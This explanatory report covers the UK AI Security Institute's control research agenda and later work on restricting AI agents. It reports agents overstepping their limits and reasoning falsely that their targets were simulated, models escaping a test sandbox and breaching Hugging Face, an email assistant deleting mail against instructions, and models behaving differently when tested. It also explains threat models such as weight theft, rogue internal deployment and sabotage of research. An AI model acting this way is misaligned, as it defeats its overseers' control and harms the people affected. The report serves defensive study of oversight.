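# The UK AI Security Institute's control research agenda: keeping AI agents within intended limits

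## What the AI Security Institute published and what it means by control

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK government. It tests advanced AI systems, often before release, and works on ways to make them safer. On 6 May 2025 AISI published a research agenda describing the problems its teams planned to work on. One section concerns control, which means measures to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if the system's goals differ from what people intended.

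The problem has become more pressing as companies let AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. A system that writes and runs software needs access to files, machines and often passwords. Whoever grants that access has to decide how much the system needs and work out what would happen if the system misused it.

### AISI and its powers

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The trade body techUK, in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), linked the new name to a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

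AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when the agenda came out, and older descriptions place it there. In July 2026 the government broke up the department. It announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, and two days later, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it specified the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

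AISI has no power to compel anyone. "AISI is not a regulator", as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company that disagrees with AISI's assessment of a risk. The arrangement proved fragile in autumn 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Unless Parliament legislates, AISI's proposals for limiting AI systems take effect only where a company chooses to adopt them.

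### The agenda of May 2025

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* has two main parts, risk research and solutions research. Risk research covers what harm advanced AI could do and how to measure it. Its six domains are cyber misuse, dual-use science (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two further teams work on measurement, one on the statistics and reliability of tests and the other on making sure a model shows its full ability when AISI tests it. Solutions research covers ways to reduce the risks, and AISI divides it into safeguard analysis, control and alignment.

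AISI's risk research and solutions research both cover control. The Autonomous Systems team, which belongs to risk research, studies whether AI models can get round control measures and how inclined they are to try. One of its projects was a set of 50 tasks for testing whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The Control team, in solutions research, develops the measures and the methods for testing them. The section headed "Control" therefore omits a good part of what AISI planned on the subject. The Autonomous Systems section also contains the plainest description of control, "restrictions and oversight".

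AISI names three routes by which such research should have an effect. Under "state awareness", it passes findings to policymakers, chiefly in the UK and US governments and among national security partners. Under "international protocols", it turns findings into standards and best practice, and tries to persuade developers and other governments to adopt them. As an "independent technical partner to labs", it tests the most advanced models, tells their developers about the weaknesses it finds and works with them on improvements. The work with developers probably matters most for control, because the companies run the systems and decide who has access to them.

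AISI also published the document to attract staff and collaborators and to encourage others to fund and work on the same problems. The Control section reflects this purpose. It mostly describes work AISI "expects" or "anticipates" doing, along with a few results from earlier work, and AISI says the section's list of future objectives is only a sample.

AISI calls the agenda "a snapshot in time" and says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It withholds all details of its dual-use science work. If the agenda doesn't mention a control measure, that is therefore weak evidence that AISI was not working on it.

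No newer agenda has replaced the 2025 text. AISI's list of its posts, as of 25 November 2026, includes only one research agenda, dated 6 May 2025. On 30 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on a page that still links to an agenda with the same name as the 2025 one, and still names the old department. The nearest thing to an update is AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from October, in which AISI sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent and observes that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a system. AISI presents that post as a view on best practice that might later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements.

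Parts of the agenda are now dated. In May 2025 AISI wrote that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, had only minimal control measures. By July 2026 it was reporting on its attempts to defeat the monitors that such companies run internally.

### What an agent is

Control mostly concerns agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. When a plain chatbot produces text, a person decides what to do with it, but the software around an agent executes some of the model's text as commands. The software returns the result of each command to the model, which uses it to write the next one. This continues until the task is finished, and nobody has to look at the steps in between.

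Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair its software. The agent has access to a file store with the company's code, a password store with the credentials for its databases and other services, and a network connection. An engineer asks it to find out why a program has stopped working. The agent reads the code and finds a fault in the link to a database. It fetches the database password to test the link, downloads a newer version of a faulty component from the internet, and runs the program again.

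Each thing the agent can do here, such as reading a file or reaching an outside address, is an affordance. The engineer gave the agent these affordances, and it used all of them for the repair, but they would also let it steal a password by reading it and sending it to an outside address. If the company removes the network connection, the agent can no longer send the password out that way, but it also can't get new components the way it did for the repair. It could still write a hidden flaw into the code, because that requires only the file store.

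### Safeguards, alignment and control

AISI's three solutions teams would each look at this coding agent with a different question in mind.

Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing or attacking the system. Somebody might ask the coding agent to write a program for breaking into a bank. Training the model to refuse such requests is a safeguard, and so is a filter that blocks them. AISI's work on safeguards also covers attacks by outsiders, such as prompt injection. An attacker could hide an instruction in the component that the agent downloads, telling it to send the passwords somewhere. The agent would then behave harmfully, but the hostile party would be a person, and AISI describes the AI systems in such cases as "otherwise benign".

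Alignment research aims to make a system's goals and actions match what people intend. A well-aligned coding agent would leave the passwords alone even if it could take them. AISI's alignment team chose to begin with honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe.

Control aims to prevent serious harm from an AI system when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. AISI starts from the premise that current alignment methods cannot guarantee that a system's goals match human intentions. In March 2025, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* defined control protocols as "safety measures that are robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". Under this definition, a measure has to work even on an agent that is looking for a way round it, not only on one that behaves normally.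 AISI therefore pairs the measures with control evaluations, in which testers try hard to make them fail. The kind of adversary the testers should imagine depends on the agenda's assumptions about the threat.

AISI says misuse safeguards are not enough because developers do not build them to withstand deliberate subversion by the AI system itself. In the coding agent example, a filter on harmful requests checks what the user asked for, which was a repair. It would find nothing harmful in that request, even if the agent sent the passwords away while doing the work.

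A single measure can serve more than one purpose. A block on unknown network addresses would stop the passwords from leaving by that route whether the attempt came from a criminal user, a hidden instruction or the agent's own goals. Safeguards and control differ in the assumed source of the harm, and therefore in the kind of test a measure has to pass. AISI does not always use "safeguards" in this narrower sense. Its alignment section opens with the worry that capable AI systems might circumvent "safeguards", where the word plainly covers protective measures of every sort.

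A more substantial tension concerns how long control can last. The Control team says it aims to keep its measures sufficient as AI progresses "towards AGI or ASI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match a capable human across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed that level. But in the alignment section of the same document, AISI describes methods of overseeing or controlling highly capable systems as "likely to be unreliable". AISI had already written in March 2025 that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability because, without further scientific progress, checking the system's work becomes too hard for the people doing it. The day after the agenda appeared, AISI's Alignment Team wrote that no known technical mitigation is reliable past AGI.

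These statements are more or less compatible. The Control team was describing a goal, the Alignment Team was estimating where things stood, and the Control team lists whether its methods will scale to AGI as an open question. On that reading, control makes imperfectly aligned systems less dangerous to use for as long as the measures hold, while others work on alignment. The short description of the control question on AISI's website fits this reading, since it concerns systems that are "somewhat misaligned".

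### Restrictions, intentions and where the agents run

In its summary of the subject, AISI gives monitoring by other AI models and "affordance restrictions" as two examples of control techniques. It does not define the second term, but from the context it must mean limiting what an agent can do, as when the company takes away the coding agent's network connection or lets it read only some files.

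The agenda does not use the phrase "intended limits". Here it means the range of actions that an agent's operator means to allow, whether or not anything enforces it. Suppose a company wants its coding agent to download components only from one approved catalogue, but has given it access to the whole internet. The agent's affordance, internet access, is then wider than the intended limit, the catalogue. An affordance restriction would bring what the agent can do closer to what the company intended. Until one is in place, the company is relying on the agent to stay within the limit unaided. AISI has had this problem in its own work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its cyber tests went beyond the remit of their task and used their internet access to act against real people.

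AISI writes that the Control team's research concentrates on AI systems deployed within the frontier developers' own systems, which is usually called internal deployment. The team focuses on these systems because they can have access to sensitive code and infrastructure, which AISI regards as giving an AI system a "unique opportunity" to bring about outcomes such as a loss of human control. At an AI company, for example, the coding agent's file store might hold the code for training the next model, and its password store might hold the passwords to the machines that store the company's model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

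Internal deployment is also the use of AI that outsiders find hardest to see, since it can begin before a company has released anything. AISI therefore built replicas of leading developers' code and infrastructure for its experiments, but people outside those companies cannot easily check how closely the replicas match the real thing. British law does not solve this problem either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the ten critical gaps it found in the UK's framework for AI safety.

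## What the agenda assumes about the threat

AISI's case for control doesn't depend on showing that any existing AI system wants to cause harm. It depends on nobody being able to rule that out, and on how much damage such a system could do from inside the company that built it. The reasoning in AISI's Control section comes down to four premises:

1. Current alignment methods can't guarantee that an AI system's goals and actions match what people intend.
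2. AI systems are becoming more capable of causing catastrophic harm.
3. An agent running inside an AI company may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure.
4. The control measures that developers used in May 2025 were minimal, and will not hold against far more capable systems.

AISI concludes that AI systems might cause a catastrophe without anyone telling them to, and that developers need stronger control measures. It concedes that minimal measures were arguably enough for the models of the time. The argument was therefore mostly about future systems, and the nineteen months since are a fair test of it.

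### The premises and the evidence since

The agenda's best-supported assumption is that alignment is not guaranteed. AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved" and that developers still cannot promise that their systems will always behave as intended. Testing does not settle the matter, because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, gives the example of Claude 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that the model often remarked on being evaluated, and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

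Casper and colleagues also observe that scientists largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. That makes AISI's talk of an AI system's "goals" somewhat questionable, but nobody can guarantee that a system's goals are the right ones without knowing what they are. The premise that no such guarantee exists is modest, because a model without one might still behave well almost all the time. AISI gives no estimate of how likely serious misalignment is.

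In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, AISI found that AI rivals or surpasses human experts in a growing number of fields. Some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from their models. These developers are mainly concerned about human attackers, but an agent with aims of its own could use the same skills. Casper and colleagues see growing evidence of the abilities that matter most for escaping control, such as evading oversight, hacking and acquiring money or computing power. However, they judge that current systems still fall short of what a loss of control would take. AISI was therefore right that capabilities were growing, but in July 2026 AI capable of a catastrophic loss of control was still a forecast.

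Access is harder to check from outside, and AISI says only that agents "may" have it. According to Casper and colleagues, developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight, so some agents work on the processes meant to keep AI systems in check. Agents may also gain access that their operators didn't plan to give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them for safety, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The breach supports AISI's general worry about access, but it is weaker evidence for the specific claim about internal deployment, because the models were being tested and the victim was another company.

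Protections are no longer "minimal" at developers that run AI monitors over their own agents, but they may not be keeping up. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could erode. By December, AISI's tests of new models showed that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. If so, harmful behaviour would be rarer, but companies would miss more of it.

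Casper and colleagues think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. On that view, better control research is only part of the answer. But the incidents they discuss include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encouraged vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, so they are weaker evidence about agents inside AI companies.

### Four harms inside an AI company

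AISI planned to build its control tests around four harms, which it maps onto its "core threat models". A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who or what could cause harm, what access they would have, and how they would cause it.

One of the harms is theft of model weights. A developer's control measures, from access limits to the off switch, work only on the copies of a model that it runs itself. The developer cannot supervise or shut down a copy running somewhere else. Whoever receives the weights also gets a frontier model without the developer's filters and account checks.

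Theft of secrets is a looser category, which AISI's agenda does not define. It would naturally include passwords and keys, and perhaps unpublished research. A stolen password matters mostly because of the access it gives, so a small theft can lead to a much larger one. Stolen research could help a competitor with weaker precautions build a comparable model.

AISI calls an unauthorised deployment inside the company a "rogue internal deployment". The model runs on the developer's own machines without the supervision the developer thinks it has. This can be serious even though, unlike in a theft, nothing leaves the company. The model would have some of the largest computing resources in the world within reach, and managers could go on believing that their control measures covered every agent.

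The harm from sabotaging safety research would probably come later. AISI expects that people might come to rely heavily on AI systems for work such as alignment research. If an AI system spoiled that work unnoticed, a company could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one and give it more access. Sabotage would also undermine the purpose of control, which is meant to give researchers time to work on alignment.

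The harms overlap. For example, sabotaged security work makes later security failures more likely, as Redwood Research, which researches AI control, notes in *Prioritizing threats for AI control*. Redwood also distinguishes harms that take only a few actions from those that require bad behaviour across many. AISI likewise describes "concentrated" failures, in which a fairly small number of actions could cause people to lose control, and mentions weight theft and rogue deployments as possible results. Sabotaging a whole research programme would usually take longer. A company that catches 99% of harmful actions may therefore do well against a saboteur who has to avoid detection many times, but still have its model weights stolen through the one action it misses.

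All four harms begin inside an AI company. Casper and colleagues describe other ways of losing control, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence. Limiting an agent's access to the company's code would do little to prevent either.

### Fault trees and the two-barrier problem

AISI's Autonomous Systems team works out how control could fail using methods from other safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. These methods include fault tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The team combines them with information from developers about their current and planned control measures. It then looks for abilities that would let a future model defeat those measures, and builds tests for those abilities.

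A fault tree starts with one unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes, which analysts connect with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes can produce the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. If analysts estimate the probability of each cause at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top.

For the coding agent with access to a database password, the event at the top of the tree is that the password reaches an outsider. An AND gate below it joins three causes: the agent tries to send the password out, a network filter fails to block the transfer, and a reviewer fails to stop it.

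An ordinary risk analysis would estimate all three. Control assumes that the agent makes the attempt, which sets the first chance at 100%. According to Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, this assumption is attractive because evaluating control only requires evaluating what a model can do, which is far easier than evaluating its alignment. Testers can have an agent try to get past the filter and count how often it succeeds, but they have no comparable way to measure whether it would try on its own.

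The outcome therefore depends on whether both barriers fail. Suppose the filter fails on 20% of attempts and the reviewer on 5%. The chance that both fail is the chance that the reviewer fails, multiplied by the chance that the filter fails on those same attempts. If the failures are independent, the filter also fails on 20% of the attempts the reviewer misses, so the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

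Now suppose the filter and the reviewer both rely on the same list of approved addresses, and a mistake in that list causes all of the reviewer's failures. Whenever the reviewer lets the password through, the filter does too. The chance that the password gets past both is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, or 5%. It can't be higher, because the reviewer still stops the other 95% of attempts, but the filter adds no protection against this event.

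Even a partial overlap makes joint failure more likely. If the faulty list causes both barriers to fail on 2% of attempts, and their remaining failures are independent, both fail on about 2.6% of attempts, two and a half times the rate under full independence. A company that multiplies its failure rates together without looking for shared causes will underestimate its risk.

These figures are for a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that could make 100 independent attempts without anyone intervening would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A capable adversary might also wait for a good moment to act, or look for a weakness that the barriers share. The failure rates therefore have to come from tests in which somebody is trying to break the barriers, because rates from everyday use could be far too low.

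A more basic limitation is that the tree includes only the routes its creators thought of. Each additional way the password could get out needs its own branch under an OR gate. Leaving out a branch has the same effect on the calculation as assuming that route is perfectly safe.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA is designed for accidents that arise from how people, rules and machines interact, including when no single part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a scenario from AISI's sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent for research, and nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy.

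The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders will not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrates on the loss of intellectual property and the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. The analyst then restates this hazard as a system constraint that the agent must not send such data to outsiders.

The analyst next draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or another AI agent. Each one gives commands and receives feedback about what happened. The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

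In Mylius's scenario, for instance, a team at the company can shut the agent down. The team might fail to shut it down while data is leaving, or shut it down when nothing is wrong. It might also act too late, or leave the agent off long after solving the problem. The last stage is to work out why each of these failures could happen. A slow shutdown might come from a missed alarm or confusion about who has authority to act.

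*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025; STAMP is the accident model underlying STPA) identifies timing and duration as especially difficult, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. A shutdown that would be prompt in a factory could come too late for an agent that needs only seconds to cause harm.

AISI's worry that protections will not keep up can also be stated as a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the operator has to strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do. A company could easily adopt this rule but would find it harder to follow, because a model that recognises tests may hide how capable it is.

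Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that less structured methods miss, and notes that frontier AI companies describe no systematic method of their own for identifying hazards. The most concrete evidence of the method's value comes from a reliability study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the study dealt with ordinary defects, not with an AI agent that might try to evade its safeguards.

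STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can complement a fault tree but not replace one. AISI was interested in extending STPA by drawing control diagrams of AI companies to find their specific vulnerabilities.

### Whether deliberate subversion is the main risk

The four harms and the assumed attempt both focus on an AI system that is trying to defeat its controls. John Wentworth (2025) argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that this should not be the main worry. He published the post that January, before the agenda came out, and was criticising control research in general.

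Wentworth deliberately simplifies AI development into two stages, an AI system of roughly human ability that can speed up research and, later, superintelligence. He thinks most of the danger lies in the later stage. As he understands it, the hope behind control is that people can use the earlier system to work out how to align the later one. Preventing the earlier system from attacking anyone is therefore not enough, because it also has to do good research.

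He expects it to produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Alignment research is particularly vulnerable because people can't safely build a superintelligence to check whether a proposed method works. A company might accept a bad solution in good faith, build the more powerful system and lose control of it. No AI system schemes in this scenario. Testers could correctly conclude that the first system was not scheming, and its proposals would still be wrong.

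Wentworth calls estimates of 2% to 20% for successful scheming by early systems "pretty sensible". But he claims that most of the risk lies elsewhere, and that control methods for near-human systems will not carry over to superintelligence.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that the post was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he did not think it justified giving control less than about 20% of the research effort on AI safety. He thought preventing early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good, though he had not estimated in detail how much it mattered. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI system as part of control, but considered getting good research out of one that isn't scheming a separate problem.

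A commenter named Tyler listed harms that control could prevent even if Wentworth was right about superintelligence. An AI system might escape to someone who would use it to engineer a pandemic, or it might start an unmonitored deployment or sabotage safety research. This list is similar to AISI's. Another commenter thought that control might be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop but still a necessary part of any plan that works.

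One commenter illustrated Wentworth's argument with invented numbers. Suppose the early stage carries a 10% risk of disaster and the later stage 99%. The chance of getting through both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, the chance rises to 0.95%. If a billion dollars spent on alignment lowers the later risk to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding. But on these numbers the alignment spending produces eighteen times the gain, which seems to me to support Wentworth's point more than refute it.

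Others in the discussion worried that control might prevent the small disasters that would otherwise alarm people into acting, or that it might make AI systems more useful for building superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris answered that control could also catch AI systems misbehaving, and that the second objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

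AISI works on alignment as well as control, so for it the dispute is mostly about how to balance the two. It had also noticed the problem of slop, and warns in the agenda's alignment section that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong". The objection most weakens the case for guarding safety research against sabotage, because testing whether an agent can ruin the research on purpose gives little evidence of whether its sincere work is any good. Preventing the theft of weights, by contrast, is worthwhile whatever the quality of the agent's research.

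### Agents that overstep to finish a task

An agent might also exceed its limits while only trying to complete its work, with no plan to escape or cause harm. Suppose the coding agent can't reach a component it needs, so it logs in with a password the engineer never meant it to use. AISI noted that the July 2026 incident in its own cyber tests was one of several that year in which agents did things during evaluations that their operators had not intended.

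The agenda's first premise covers this case because it concerns actions as well as goals. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) explicitly counts respecting given limits as part of alignment. The barriers can also cover it, since a network filter works the same way whatever the agent's reason for sending out a password.

The assumptions work less well for choosing what to test. An overzealous agent may cause harm that is not among AISI's four, such as harm to members of the public with no connection to the company. It may also overstep thousands of times a day during routine work, whereas a schemer might wait for one good opportunity. A reviewer looking for hostile plans could approve an action that comes with an innocent explanation.

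Such explanations are not always sound. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the evaluation in which the incident had occurred. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This behaviour is hard to classify as either honest error or deliberate subversion.

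By December 2026 AISI was describing control more broadly. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring should detect. A company using the 2025 agenda as its guide therefore needs to include ordinary tasks with tempting shortcuts in its tests, as well as agents instructed to steal or sabotage.

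## Restricting what an agent can reach and do

An agent's limits can mean what its operator intends, what its instructions say, or what the computer systems around it allow. Whether the agent has overstepped depends on which of these is meant. Instructions usually state only part of what the operator intends, and the systems allow or block each action regardless of intent or instructions. Some of the best-known agent incidents of 2026 happened where these limits differed.

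### Intended, instructed and enforced limits

Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent suspects an unusual customer record, so it copies the whole customer database to a shared test machine and starts experimenting. Its database password lets it make the copy, and nobody has told it not to. But everyone who uses the test machine can now read the records. The engineer would have refused immediately, so the copying was outside the intended limits.

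The company could respond by telling the agent never to copy customer data. This instructed limit works if the model notices the instruction, understands it as the company does and obeys it. Or the company could give the agent a password that opens only a database of invented customers. This limit is enforced, so the real records stay out of reach whatever the model does.

An AI agent may not obey a limit that is set only by instruction. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant with access to someone's accounts. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began mass-deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Giving the assistant permission to read and sort messages but not delete them would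 have prevented this.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can produce the right result and still use more authority than the task required. It proposes judging this separately for each task, against an "envelope" of authority sufficient for that task. For example, opening the password store is reasonable when the task is to test a database link, but not when it is to correct a spelling mistake.

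Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often models overreach in this way. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools that could all complete the task, three of which had more power than the task needed. The less powerful tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted an overreach when an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios. On coding tasks, the rate ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to almost 66% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

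Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 overreached 53 times. It chose a powerful tool straight away in only five of those cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. That is a bad sign for coding agents, which often run into errors.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note on each tool's power to its description. The notes reduced the selection of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19 percentage points. Notes in the same format that gave a response time instead had no such effect, so the models were evidently using the information about power. Often, though, the notes only delayed the switch to a powerful tool. They worked best when combined with an instruction to use as little power as possible. In the strongest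 case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 19% to 51%. In the other 49%, the model either used a powerful tool or didn't finish. Parkinson and colleagues present the notes as a simple addition to enforcement, not as a substitute for it.

Newer models may do better on these tests, but nobody had asked the tested models to get around any limits. An instruction does very little to stop an agent that is trying to get around them, so control depends on enforced limits.

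Enforced limits can also fail, because they depend on the software that enforces them. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, they escaped partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

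### What the agenda says about restriction

AISI names affordance restrictions as a control technique but says almost nothing more about them. It doesn't say which permissions a company should remove, how to work out what an agent needs, or when access becomes too dangerous to grant. Its examples of new protocols to develop are ways of monitoring agents, auditing them and preventing them from colluding.

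The Control section includes a related plan, in which AISI wanted to add a realistic codebase for identity and access management (IAM) to ControlArena, its open-source collection of test environments. IAM is how an organisation identifies its users and programs and decides what each may access. Agents in this environment would probably work on the IAM code itself. For example, a tester might ask an agent to fix a fault in the access rules while also trying to widen its own access unnoticed. This would be a valuable test because access rules don't really restrict an agent that can rewrite them, but a company couldn't use the results to decide how strict its rules should be.

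AISI also expected to study, with help from security experts, what carries over from "traditional security (targeted at human threats)" to the control of agents. The closest human counterpart to a misaligned agent in an AI company is an employee who has legitimate access and turns against the employer, though AISI doesn't mention insiders. Organisations have long guarded against such employees by dividing sensitive duties between several staff, limiting what each person can access, and cancelling access when somebody leaves.

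Some safeguards against human insiders, such as restricting access, transfer easily to AI models. Vetting and the threat of prison are harder to apply, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, which could share the same flaw. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds that most official frameworks on insider risk refer to "a person", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models at all. It argues that this coverage gap could make the national security risk from a model higher than the risk from its human counterparts.

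AISI's Autonomous Systems team also planned to test when a ban on communication between agents would fail. A developer might impose such a ban to prevent the agents from carrying out a coordinated attack. Here, too, AISI was more interested in how a restriction could fail than in how to set one up.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Much of the missing detail appeared a year later in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published on 1 May 2026. The British co-author was the National Cyber Security Centre, which also works with AISI.

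The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. Most of their examples involve an attacker who hijacks an agent or an agent that misunderstands its job, though they recognise that agents may deceive people or behave differently under evaluation. Their strongest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". AISI's central case, an agent working on the code that trains an AI company's next model, plainly falls outside that limit, so the agencies would advise against it. Their mechanisms are still useful there, but the agencies never presented them as sufficient.

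The guidance is based on least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. In one of its scenarios, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through it. No alarm goes off because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's. With narrower permissions, the attacker could still have got in but could have done much less.

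To apply the rule, an organisation limits each permission to particular resources, operations and times, and checks it again at every request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides this process into separate decisions. In the coding agent's case, the company would decide whether the agent sees a database tool and whether the current step calls for it. It would then decide which records the agent may request and how much of the reply reaches the model. If the agent starts a helper agent, the helper should get only what its part of the job requires. These limits help most against theft, because they reduce the data an agent can read and pass on.

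The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. If ten agents share a key, the company can't tell which of them used it, and can't shut one out without shutting out the rest. The agencies also want a registry of approved agents, with the company's systems refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. This would hamper a rogue internal deployment, since an unregistered copy of a model couldn't use other services. The copy might still run on a machine it had already taken over, or steal a registered agent's key.

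Short-lived credentials are less useful to an agent that steals them. The agent receives a password that expires when the job is complete, instead of one that works for years. For powerful actions, it gets a credential only at the moment of use. O'Reilly describes an attack in which a human operator gave an AI agent root credentials (which give full control of a machine) obtained in an earlier breach. The agent then spread through the victim's systems, extracted more credentials and destroyed data without further human help. Had the original credentials expired, the attacker would have needed another way in. However, expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a password while it is valid.

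Network limits control what leaves the organisation. The agencies recommend keeping agents in separate parts of the network, so that a problem in one part doesn't spread, and having a person approve outgoing connections where a mistake would be serious. A company can also allow connections only to addresses on a list. This is the most direct barrier to the theft of model weights and secrets. It helps much less against sabotaged research or a rogue deployment, because neither needs an outside connection.

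The guidance calls for human approval before an agent takes high-impact or irreversible actions. In its example, an agent can write to any file on the company's devices so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, deleting a record that investigators might have needed. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent making that decision could classify a harmful action as routine. Reviewers have limited time, so a company has to choose these actions carefully.

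The last measure is to extend autonomy gradually. An organisation starts an agent on simple tasks, perhaps in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), then gives it more access as evidence of good behaviour builds up and removes access if something goes wrong. This works well for finding ordinary faults before they can do much harm. It is the weakest of the measures against a deliberate saboteur, because an agent with hostile aims has a strong reason to behave well until it has the access it wants. Months of faultless work on small tasks would therefore not distinguish it from a trustworthy agent.

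### The coding agent's permissions

The table applies these ideas to the repair job from the start of the report, with an AI developer as the company.

| Resource | What the agent needs | What the company refuses | What the refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | To read the broken program and edit a separate copy | Other projects, including training code, and edits to the live version | The agent misses faults that begin in another project, and an engineer has to install the repair |
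| Passwords | One temporary password for a test database | All other passwords, and any that outlasts the job | If the fault involves a second service, the agent has to ask and wait |
| Database | To read and change invented records | Real customer records | The agent can't test the link to the real database or reproduce crashes that only real data cause |
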